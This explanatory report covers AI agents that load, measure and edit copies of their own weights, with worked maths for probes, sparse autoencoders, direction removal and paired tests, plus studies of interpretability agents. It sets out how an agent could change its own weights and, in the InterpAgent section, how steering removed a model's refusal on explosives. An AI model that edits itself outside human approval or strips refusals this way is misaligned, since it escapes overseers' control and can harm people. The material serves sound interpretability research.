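# AI agents that inspect and edit copies of their own weights

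## What it means for an AI agent to inspect its own weights

In weight self-inspection, an AI agent studies the weights of the language model it runs on. Weights are the numbers, fixed after training, that determine how a model turns input into output. A language model that can run code and has the file containing its weights could load a copy and measure it with the tools interpretability researchers use to study what happens inside neural networks. It could also change some of the weights in the copy and run it to see the effect. Proposals for machines that modify themselves go back to the 1940s, but the first published claim that a language model had improved its own weights by editing them dates from November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

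### Weights, activations and what a running model receives

A neural network starts out as random numbers. Training runs text through it and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the output improves. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeats a common description of language models as "grown, not built". Nobody chooses the individual numbers or knows beforehand what any one of them will do.

A checkpoint is a file or set of files that stores a model's weights at one moment. The checkpoint for Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta lets anyone download, is a folder of roughly 140 gigabytes, according to why-how's *What are 'weights' in an LLM?*, an anonymous explainer. That is two bytes per weight. The program that does the arithmetic is only a few hundred lines long, and it would produce gibberish if random numbers replaced the weights. A checkpoint stores the weights in named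 grids of numbers called tensors. *Self-WSP* (2026), a preprint, describes a small model that edits its own weights and is allowed to change 318 tensors across 24 layers.

To answer a question, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers in order. This run is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights. The temporary numbers that the model computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The list the model holds for each token at each layer is called a hidden state.

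A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the two kinds of number relate. Suppose its weights are 0.5 and −0.2 for the first output, and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the first output is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1 and the second is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7. The next layer receives only these two outputs. A layer with weights 0.1 and 0 for the first output, and 0.7 and 0 for the second, would give the same outputs for these inputs. The outputs that later layers receive are therefore not enough to determine the weights that produced them.

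The usual notation also shows this. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) writes a model as M<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for all the weights, and its response to a problem x as a draw from M<sub>θ</sub>(· | x). The weights define the function that processes the input x, and they are never part of x. A running model therefore cannot look up its own weights, although everything it computes depends on them.

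The weights of a very small network can be pasted into a prompt as text, and several of the experiments from November 2026 gave models the weights of other networks this way. A large model has far too many weights for this. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released in 2026, has 550 billion weights and accepts up to one million tokens of input, according to Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #208*. Even at one token per weight, the prompt would hold at most one in every 550,000 weights.

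An agent can get around this limit by running code. A tool-using agent is a language model in a loop that lets it run code or call other tools and read the results. The model writes a few lines of Python, a separate program executes them, and the output comes back as text in the model's next input. If the code opens a checkpoint and prints the largest number in a matrix, the model learns that number the same way it would learn the contents of a spreadsheet. The agent can also have the copy answer questions and record its activations. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person with a network on their computer can see its neurons, the connections between them and which neurons activate. An agent that has its own checkpoint and can run it can see the same things.

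Most agents today don't have access to their own weights. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and the agent's code normally runs on a different machine. Fan and colleagues used an open model with 27 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and supplied the files themselves.

### Three activities that share a name

People use "self-inspection" for at least three activities. One is introspection, in which a model reports on its own internal state by drawing on that state rather than on outside measurements. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether it is processing a particular idea. The reply counts as introspection only if it depends on the model's internal state. A model can also answer correctly by relying on training text about how language models work or by rereading its own earlier output, but an outside observer could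 do the same.

A model that calls a tool to change its own activations while it computes is doing something different. The tool usually steers the model by adding a chosen direction to the activations. Astral Codex Ten illustrates a direction with a network of three neurons. If their average activations on texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those three numbers define a candidate "cat direction". Adding them to the activations of the running model should push its output towards cats. The weights stay the same, and the direct effect stops when the tool stops adding the direction.

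From here on, this report focuses on tool-based self-inspection, in which a model studies a copy of itself on disk, and uses introspection and activation tools as comparisons. The editor is the model that does the inspecting or editing, and the target is the model under study. Here the target is a copy of the editor, and the editor learns about it only through code and measurements. Anyone with the same file could run the same code and check the numbers, but an introspective report can't be checked this way.

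How closely the editor and target match varies between experiments. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the editor's own weights never changed. Its edits applied only to the runs of the target that it requested, so if an edit ruined the target, the editor could still notice the damage and try something else. In *Self-WSP*, the software also tries each edit on a copy, but a successful copy becomes both editor and target, so every edit it keeps changes how the model proposes the next one. Fan and colleagues also gave an intact model a copy of itself in which they had overwritten a block of weights with noise. This target was "self" in a looser sense, because the damage made it differ from the editor.

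An agent can use a copy of its weights to closely reconstruct what it computed earlier, but not to see what it is computing at that moment. The same weights and text produce very nearly the same activations, so the agent can run the copy on one of its earlier answers and measure the activations that went with it. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), another preprint on self-editing, includes a tool that runs the current weights on a problem together with the model's answer. The editor can then compare how a layer behaves when the reasoning succeeds and when it fails. The model still reads the result as output from a program, so this is a measurement of its own past reasoning.

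### From Turing's lecture to agents that run experiments

Alan Turing raised the possibility of self-modifying machines in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his life, lists it as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He was describing the Automatic Computing Engine, which was designed to keep instructions in the same memory as data, so that a program could overwrite parts of itself. Turing said that letting the machine "alter its own instructions" would provide a mechanism for learning from experience, "but this of course does not get us very far", as quoted in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network that could learn to run and improve the procedure for changing its own weights. He called it a thought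 experiment, and Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a practical version, tested on small learning tasks and games, came only in 2022. Schmidhuber also proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, replaced proof with testing. It rewrote the agent code around a language model but did not change the model's weights.

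Source code is suited to inspection and editing because people designed it to be read, and a programmer can look at a line and say what would happen without it. The usual objection to treating a neural network the same way is that its weights are numbers without names or comments. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* points out that weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour, but that information is hard to extract. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with a system called SEAL, in which the model writes its own training data and instructions for the update. Ordinary training then changes the weights, so the model need not know where any change lands. Interpretability researchers have tried to read networks directly, with mixed results. They first looked for single neurons that represented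 single concepts, but did not find that arrangement. In 2023 they had some success using smaller networks to match combinations of neurons to concepts, but by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were producing conflicting maps of the same model. From 2024 on, researchers also began to give the experiments to agents, which form a hypothesis about part of another network, test it with code and revise it.

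### The reports of November 2026 and what they leave open

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. According to the Hindustan Times, they claimed that Astra could tell from a small network's weights alone that it played the video game Pong, and that Astra had repaired one network and written another. They called this weight-space programming, which *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, using a description in ordinary language, without gradient descent (the training method that calculates which way to adjust each weight). Astra's targets were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. In their preprint dated 19 November,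 Fan and colleagues made the editor and the target the same model, a step the post had left for future work. They call this self-rewriting. *Self-WSP* and *Recursive Self-Editing* appeared by the end of the month.

Objections came just as quickly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites critical replies, including one titled "LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights" and another that calls the MIT post misleading. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, warns that claims of this kind "are easy to over-read". The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the work by Fan and colleagues by 26 November.

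The most basic dispute is whether a model can improve a copy of itself at all, and resolving it requires a fair comparison. An agent that tries many edits and keeps the one with the best score will often show a gain on the problems it used for choosing, because some edits score well by luck. Fan and colleagues therefore count an edit as a success only if the edited model is more accurate than the unedited one on problems not used while making the edit.

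An agent that achieves a real gain may have worked out what a group of weights does and changed it for that reason, or it may have tried changes until a test score rose. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* emphasizes this distinction. An agent that understands a change can predict what else it will affect, but one that found the change by search knows only the scores it measured, and could miss harm that an edit for mathematics does to other abilities. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, is meant to separate the two cases by setting fixed limits on edits and auditing the computation each agent uses. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who had no part in the MIT work, told the Hindustan Times that the abilities probably emerged only because the model's training included earlier experiments in which people did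 the same thing. Applying a published method to a new network is useful, but an agent can do it without understanding the weights in any depth.

It is also unclear whether the editor benefits from being the same model as the one it edits. Such a benefit is called privileged access, an advantage in describing itself that a model has over other equally able models. There is no obvious reason to expect it when a model studies a copy of itself, since any other model could receive the same files and measurements. A fair test would give the same checkpoint and tools to a different model of similar ability and compare the two. An experiment that pairs each model only with itself can show that self-editing works, but not whether being the same model helps.

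The steps also differ in the access they require. Reading a checkpoint requires the file. Recording activations also requires hardware that can run the model. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, that means four NVIDIA B200 processors, even after compression has cut the checkpoint from about 1.1 terabytes to 331 gigabytes. An agent that edits needs somewhere to save the changed weights, and someone has to decide whether the edited copy may replace the model in use. Fan and colleagues let their model read and change the weights in a Python session and request 20 forward passes. They blocked training and gave the session no network connection, and they ask that a person confirm every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it.

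## How an agent would do it, step by step

An agent that studies its own weights works in a loop. It identifies the checkpoint it runs on and loads a copy. It records the copy's activations on texts it chooses and forms a hypothesis about which part of the network causes some behaviour. It then measures that part, changes it in a scratch copy, tests the changed copy against the original, and keeps or discards the change.

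van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results, so it determines what the model can do at each step. In the sessions run by Fan and colleagues, the model takes one action per turn. It can run Python on the weights, have the weights answer practice problems, or request hidden states for texts of its choice. Before the first turn, the harness has the target answer some practice problems (usually 256) and reports its accuracy, how many answers ran out of tokens and how many ended in repetition. When the conversation passes 90,000 tokens, the harness starts a new one from the task description, the model's notes and a log of its forward passes. The model can easily lose track of a finding that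 it hasn't written into its notes by then.

mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide*, which documents a library of interpretability tools, sets up a similar loop for coding agents. A person writes the research question and the file that loads the model and defines the measurements. The agent may rewrite only the experiment file, and each experiment goes into a log with its hypothesis and conclusion.

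### Which checkpoint is the agent's own

An agent's own checkpoint is the set of weights that produces its tokens, with the numerical precision and any additions the server uses. The product name often isn't enough to identify the file.

Many servers run a quantised version of a model, with weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.5-27B*, a guide to running the model that Fan and colleagues used, lists three versions. The 16-bit version needs one H200 processor or two H100s, the 8-bit version fits on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the 4-bit version fits on one with 24 gigabytes. All three go by the same name, but their weights differ slightly, so an agent that runs at 4 bits and opens the 16-bit file is not studying the exact weights it runs on. This probably makes little difference to a broad question, such as which layers respond to arithmetic.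 It matters more for small edits, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a slight change may round back to the original value.

Adapters can cause a larger mismatch. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. In LoRA, a common type, the adapter stores two thin matrices B and A for a weight matrix W, and the layer computes with W + BA instead of W. Seer, a software framework that lets agents run interpretability experiments, therefore takes the name of the base model as well as the adapter. An agent that opened only the base file would miss the adapter's changes to the model.

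Some products also screen requests to the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's help pages, the classifiers check every user request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. A transcript under the Fable 5 name can therefore contain text from two checkpoints, and studying one would not explain what the other wrote. Anthropic says it informs users whenever the older model answers, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were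 getting.

An agent could compare its past answers with answers from the copy, but small differences in the weights are hard to detect this way. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three statistical tests on three open models and their quantised versions. None of the tests reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an auditor can sometimes detect a 4-bit model substituted for a 16-bit one, depending on the prompts and the model. Different answers also don't prove that the weights differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software produced different outputs from the same weights and settings.

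The simplest solution is for the server's operator to state the precision, any adapters and the file's hash (a short code computed from its contents). The agent can then compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. It should also check that the copy works, since *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents that some quantised files in public registries do not. Fan and colleagues avoided the problem because they controlled the server. Their harness ran the editor and the target in the same software and restored the editor's weights before each reply.

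### Loading the copy and reading it through code

The model's 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Qwen, the team behind the model, gives its context length as 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000. Assuming one token per weight, even the extended window would hold only about one weight in 27,000. A single matrix can also be too large. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token separately. The MLP's output matrix has 5,120 rows and 17,408 columns, or about 89 million weights, roughly 340 times as many as the standard window would hold.

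The harness further limits how much the model can read. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, it allows 200 code runs and cuts off the output of each at 10,000 characters. If each printed number takes eight characters, the model can read at most 250,000 numbers in a session, or about one weight in 108,000.

The agent therefore has to compute summaries and read those. One useful summary is the size of a matrix's largest weight divided by the median size of its weights. This ratio takes every weight into account but is a single number, so the agent can compare hundreds of matrices in a short table. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) computes this ratio and a similar one for row lengths for every matrix before running the network. An unusually high ratio can be a sign of corrupted values, but the agent can learn almost nothing about what a matrix does from a normal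 ratio.

In *Self-WSP*, the harness computes the summaries because the editor has only 0.8 billion weights and can't analyse files freely. The editor sees the names and shapes of the tensors it may edit and picks one or two. It then receives their means, standard deviations, row and column lengths, and up to 64 individual values.

Fan and colleagues separate reading the file from running the copy. Their Python session has no GPU, the processor usually needed to run a model, and blocks code that loads a model. The target therefore runs only when the editor uses one of its 20 forward passes. One request counts as one pass, even if it covers hundreds of texts. Seer can let an agent do both in one notebook by renting a remote GPU, downloading the model and allowing the agent to run any code. According to its documentation, this costs one to two dollars an hour, and a typical experiment takes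 10 to 60 minutes. Seer also has a restricted mode in which the agent can call only functions written for it by a person.

### Recording activations and finding a direction

To find out what the weights do, the agent runs the copy on texts and records the activations. In Fan and colleagues' harness, one request covers up to 256 texts of at most 8,192 tokens each. With 64 layers, 5,120 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, a complete record takes about 655 kilobytes per token, or about 1.4 terabytes for a full request. The agent can instead ask for the average over the tokens of each text, which reduces the record to about 168 megabytes.

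The choice of texts matters more than the amount. The agent usually collects two groups of texts that differ in the behaviour it wants to explain, such as answers that finish and answers that run out of tokens, and subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's. Suppose a toy model has hidden states of three numbers, with an average of (1, 1, 1) for finished answers and (4, 5, 1) for unfinished ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hypothesis would be that movement along u is related to failing to stop.

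The agent also has to choose a layer. The layer with the largest difference can be a poor choice, because hidden states often get larger towards the end of the network and every difference grows with them. Yao ranks layers with a score that corrects for this:

S = ‖μ₋ − μ₊‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average hidden states, and the denominator is the sum of the variances within each group. A layer with a squared distance of 25 between these averages and a total variance of 50 scores 0.5. A later layer with a squared distance of 100 and a total variance of 1,000 scores only 0.1, even though its averages are further apart.

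A linear probe uses the same two groups but learns the direction from individual examples. It gives the probability that a hidden state h belongs to the second group:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

The vector w has one entry per coordinate of h, and b is a single number. If the label y is 1 for the second group and 0 for the first, training chooses w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

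over the labelled examples. This loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. For a width of 5,120, the probe has 5,121 adjustable numbers.

Probes can easily mislead an agent that has few examples. With 40 texts and 5,120 coordinates, some w will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the agent assigns the labels at random. The agent should therefore score the probe on texts that it didn't use for training. It should also check for simpler differences between the groups. For example, answers that run out of tokens are longer than answers that finish, so a probe trained to tell them apart might just detect length.

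A probe that passes these checks shows that the hidden state contains the information, but later layers might not use it. Activation patching tests whether they do. mlxterp's guide has an example with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The agent runs both, inserts one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards the answer for the Eiffel Tower. If the output moves a long way, that component carries information the model uses to answer. Steering the copy along u gives similar evidence.

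### Splitting activations into features

An agent can train a probe only for a property it has already thought of. Dictionary learning doesn't need labels. Its usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a hidden state h into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the list:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(h − b<sub>pre</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>)

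ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub> f + b<sub>pre</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of offsets, b<sub>pre</sub> and b<sub>enc</sub>, to minimise the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

over many hidden states. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting the balance between them. Training also holds each column of W<sub>dec</sub> at length 1. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns to compensate.

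A small example shows why this favours sparse descriptions. Take the hidden state (3, 4), offsets of zero and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the state exactly with features of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it alone with a feature of 5, for a penalty of only 5λ. However, the penalty also makes this feature slightly too small. If the feature has size a, the total loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. Some autoencoders avoid this error by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest features. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of 64 autoencoders for another model with 27 billion weights, keeps the 50 largest.

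A full set of autoencoders can be larger than the model it describes. For a width of 5,120 and 16 features per dimension, an autoencoder has 81,920 features. W<sub>enc</sub> and W<sub>dec</sub> each contain 5,120 × 81,920 numbers, or about 419 million, and the autoencoder has about 839 million in total with the offsets. A set for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B has about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself. Qwen has released autoencoders of this width for the model, and Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists them layer by layer for download.

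Downloading is also the only realistic option for an agent with a small compute budget. The *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* autoencoders were each trained on 110 million tokens of text about code. An agent in Fan and colleagues' harness could record hidden states for at most 42 million tokens, even if it used all 20 of its forward passes, and the harness blocks the gradients that training requires. But a downloaded autoencoder works best on the kind of text it was trained on. The suite includes earlier versions, trained on 50 million tokens, that reconstruct the model's thinking text better than the final versions do. Any edit to the model also changes its hidden states, so the autoencoder may fit them less well after each edit.

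Features come without labels, so mlxterp has a language model suggest one from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. It then checks whether other texts on the same subject activate the feature too. The agent should treat a label as a guess until it passes a check like this.

### Editing a scratch copy

Direction removal turns a hypothesis about a direction into a change in the weights. Suppose a matrix W writes its output into the hidden state, and u is a direction of length 1. The edit is

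W ← W − α u uᵀ W

where α is the fraction to remove. The row of numbers uᵀW gives the amount that W writes along u for each of its inputs. Because uᵀu = 1, the edited matrix writes uᵀW − α uᵀW = (1 − α) uᵀW along u. Its output in every direction at right angles to u stays the same.

Let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the earlier example, and let α = 0.5. Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which maps two inputs to three outputs.

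1. What W writes along u is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 1) = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Multiplying this by each entry of u gives u uᵀ W, with the rows (0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64) and (0, 0).
3. Subtracting half of it from W leaves the rows (0.82, −0.24), (−0.24, 0.68) and (1, 1).
4. What the edited matrix writes along u is 0.6 × (0.82, −0.24) + 0.8 × (−0.24, 0.68) = (0.3, 0.4), half the original amount.

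The direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) is at right angles to u. Both the original and the edited matrix write (0.8, −0.6) along it.

The formula weakens what one matrix writes along u, but other matrices can still write along u. In the models that Fan and colleagues studied, every layer has two output matrices, one for its attention block and one for its MLP, so an agent has to decide how many to edit. The edit also applies to every input, so if the model uses u for something useful elsewhere, the edit weakens that too. A good control is to weaken a random direction by the same fraction. If the random edit helps as much, the agent has little reason to believe its explanation of u.

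Fan and colleagues' harness saves only the tensors that the model has replaced and swaps them in when it runs the edited version, so the scratch copy doesn't have to be a second 54-gigabyte file. An edited MLP output matrix takes up about 178 megabytes. The harness blocks edits to the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer. It also blocks edits that multiply a whole tensor by a constant, because these could act like a change in how randomly the model samples its words.

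Saving an edit can alter it slightly, because the harness stores weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. A change of less than half that gap can disappear in rounding, so the agent should reload the saved tensor and measure what changed.

### Testing the edit and deciding whether to keep it

A paired test has the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Suppose there are m problems with n answers each, and write g⁰<sub>ij</sub> and g¹<sub>ij</sub> for the grades of answer j to problem i before and after the edit, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The change on problem i is

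d<sub>i</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> (g¹<sub>ij</sub> − g⁰<sub>ij</sub>)

and the test reports the mean change and its standard error:

δ̂ = (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

SE(δ̂) = √[ Σ<sub>i</sub> (d<sub>i</sub> − δ̂)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

The standard error estimates how much δ̂ would vary if the agent repeated the test on other problems of the same kind. The agent calculates it from one difference per problem because answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

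Suppose the agent tests both versions on the same 100 problems, with one answer per problem from each version. Ten answers go from wrong to right, eight go from right to wrong and 82 keep the same grade. The mean change is 2 percentage points and the standard error is about 4.3 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or even with harm. The agent would need about 1,800 problems to bring the standard error down to 1 point. If it tested the two versions on different problems, 100 for each, the standard error would be about 7.1 points at an accuracy of about 50 per cent. Using the same problems helps because a hard problem is hard for both versions, so its difficulty cancels when the agent subtracts one score from the other.

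One forward pass in Fan and colleagues' harness returns at most 256 answers from each version, so a single test can detect only fairly large effects. If an agent tries 20 edits that have no real effect, each with a standard error of 4.3 points, the best one will appear to gain about 8 points on average by chance, assuming the tests are independent. In Fan and colleagues' later sessions, the harness guards against this by testing the edit once on reserved problems that the model can't read. The model then submits the edit or withdraws it.

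*Self-WSP* uses a fixed rule to decide which edits to keep. The software tests each edit on two separate batches of practice questions and keeps it only if the combined score rises and neither batch gets worse. With 32 questions per batch, a gain of one correct answer was enough, and many of the edits it kept turned out to be harmful. Yao adds a check on other abilities. The software keeps an edit only if the mean change is large enough, both on its own and relative to its standard error, and accuracy on a separate set of tasks falls by no more than a small allowance. Otherwise it restores the earlier weights.

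Yao's software is a fixed program with no language model. It profiles the weights, compares activations, chooses from a short list of standard edits and runs the paired test. An agent is useful when the list doesn't contain the right hypothesis. It can choose new texts to compare, think of another explanation when a test fails and write new code. However, *WeightBench* found that leading agents could not yet repair language models reliably.

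### Why there is no paradox, and what goes unexamined

An agent can inspect a copy of its own weights without an infinite regress, because the checkpoint is a finite file whose contents were fixed before the session began. A regress would arise only if the description had to be part of the system it describes, since a complete description would then have to include another description, and so on. When the agent prints some of the checkpoint's numbers, they only add text to the running model's context. Even in *Self-WSP*, where a successful edit replaces the editor, each version writes the next, which then takes over.

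An agent could run the copy on its own current context to predict what it is about to say. But reading the prediction adds text to the agent's context, so the prediction may no longer hold. The agent could read that it will answer "yes" and then answer "no" without contradiction, because it and the copy responded to different inputs.

The main obstacle is the amount there is to examine. Fan and colleagues' harness allows 20 forward passes, so an agent that spent them all on reading hidden states could cover 5,120 texts. Qwen gives the model's vocabulary as 248,320 tokens, enough for about 15 quadrillion three-token sequences. A full set of autoencoders for 64 layers has about 5.2 million features, which would still take an agent two months to check at one per second.

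Summaries cover all the weights, but they reveal only what the agent thought to compute. A table of maximum values makes it easy to spot a corrupted weight hundreds of times larger than its neighbours, but not a behaviour that depends on many weights of ordinary size. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, and none of the agent's texts contain it, the recorded activations will probably look normal too.

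## Studies of agents that use interpretability tools on other models

Researchers have mostly tested interpretability agents on other models, though an agent studying its own weights would need the same skills. In these experiments, agents often produce useful explanations but are less reliable at testing them. Tools for inspecting the target's internals help a great deal in some settings, but in others an agent learns about as much by sending the target ordinary prompts.

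### MAIA and how to score an explanation

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent for studying models that process images. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, and wrote Python programs that called a small library of tools. One tool returned the 15 images from a standard dataset that most strongly activated a chosen neuron. Others generated or edited images, so the agent could check, for example, whether a neuron that responds to a bow tie on a pet also responds to one on a child.

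MAIA's main task was to describe single neurons, 100 from each of three vision models. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which new images would activate the neuron. They compared MAIA's descriptions with those of human experts who used the same tools and those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a neuron from the images that activate it most, without running experiments. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. A second copy of GPT-4 then matched every description to the prompts it fitted best and worst, and the researchers generated images from those prompts and measured the neuron's response. MAIA's descriptions beat MILAN's in all three models and were often about as good as the experts'.

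Real neurons have no known correct labels, so the researchers also built 85 artificial ones. Some responded to a single concept, and others only to a combination, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to the experts' 53 per cent of the time.

Another experiment tested whether MAIA's conclusions were useful. An image classifier had learned to recognise dog breeds partly from the background, because each breed usually appeared in the same kind of place in the training images. Its accuracy on test images with different backgrounds was 73.1 per cent. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the breed itself. A classifier trained on those 22 alone reached 83.7 per cent. Using 22 random neurons gave 70.5 per cent on average,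 and using 22 that a standard statistical method chose from the same images gave 75.7 per cent. The statistical method outperformed MAIA only when it had images with balanced backgrounds, which raised its result to 86.5 per cent.

MAIA still needed a person to steer it. It tended to look for evidence supporting its first idea and drew conclusions from too few images. To partly correct for this, it could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without seeing the earlier experiments. According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), MAIA also had to put all its code in one function, whereas a later agent, SAIA, can write several blocks of code and reuse the results of earlier experiments.

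### Features in language models

*SAGE* (2025) applies the same approach to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Its agent proposes several explanations for a feature instead of accepting a single suggested label, then tests each one on new texts. The paper reports that this produces more accurate descriptions.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present a similar system called InterpAgent for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each candidate description of a feature, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and records the activations. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, such as whether a language model can use the description to tell activating texts from others. Then it revises the description and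 tries again, up to four times.

One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The refined label added that the feature responded to informal French. Overall, a refined description ranked first for 83.3 per cent of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, 79.2 per cent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 63.5 per cent of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

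These figures are weaker evidence of a consistent improvement than Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take them to be, because up to four refined descriptions competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first for 80 per cent of features by chance. The results for each round are also consistent with chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the original description won for 20.5 per cent of 200 features in one layer, and each of the four refinements won for between 17.5 and 24.5 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than chance would predict. A fairer comparison would put the original against a single refined description, chosen before the final scoring.

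InterpAgent can also search for features. The user supplies texts in labelled groups, such as Spanish and other languages, and the agent tests whether each feature activates differently between the groups. A language model then screens the many candidates and keeps 0.2 to 4 per cent. The features it kept for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content all activated more strongly on matching texts than on random ones. This is not very strong evidence, because the agent had selected them for this property.

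A causal test gives better evidence. The agent found a direction related to explosives and steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 away from it. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request about explosives, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally. The demonstration used only a handful of prompts, so it doesn't show how often the agent finds directions that work this well.

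### Circuits, and explanations without experiments

A circuit is a group of attention heads and MLP blocks that together produce some behaviour. Software can already locate many circuits, but people still do most of the work of explaining what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this work.

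One study tested an agent called HYVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Because the programs are known, so are the correct roles of all 163 components. HYVE receives a circuit and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role and intervenes on the component to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries another, up to a total of three per component. It then labels each component with one of five roles and describes the task of the whole circuit.

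| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the circuit's task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role labels are easier than they appear, because an agent that always gave the most common label would get 44 per cent right. The descriptions are harder, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them.

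The three closed models nearly always proposed roles that fitted what they had observed. Most failures came when they tried to test those proposals. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 for whether a planned experiment would test the proposed role. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, often because of mistakes with tensor shapes or library functions. Newer models probably make fewer coding mistakes. An experiment that runs without errors but doesn't test the proposed role is more worrying, because nothing alerts the agent to the problem.

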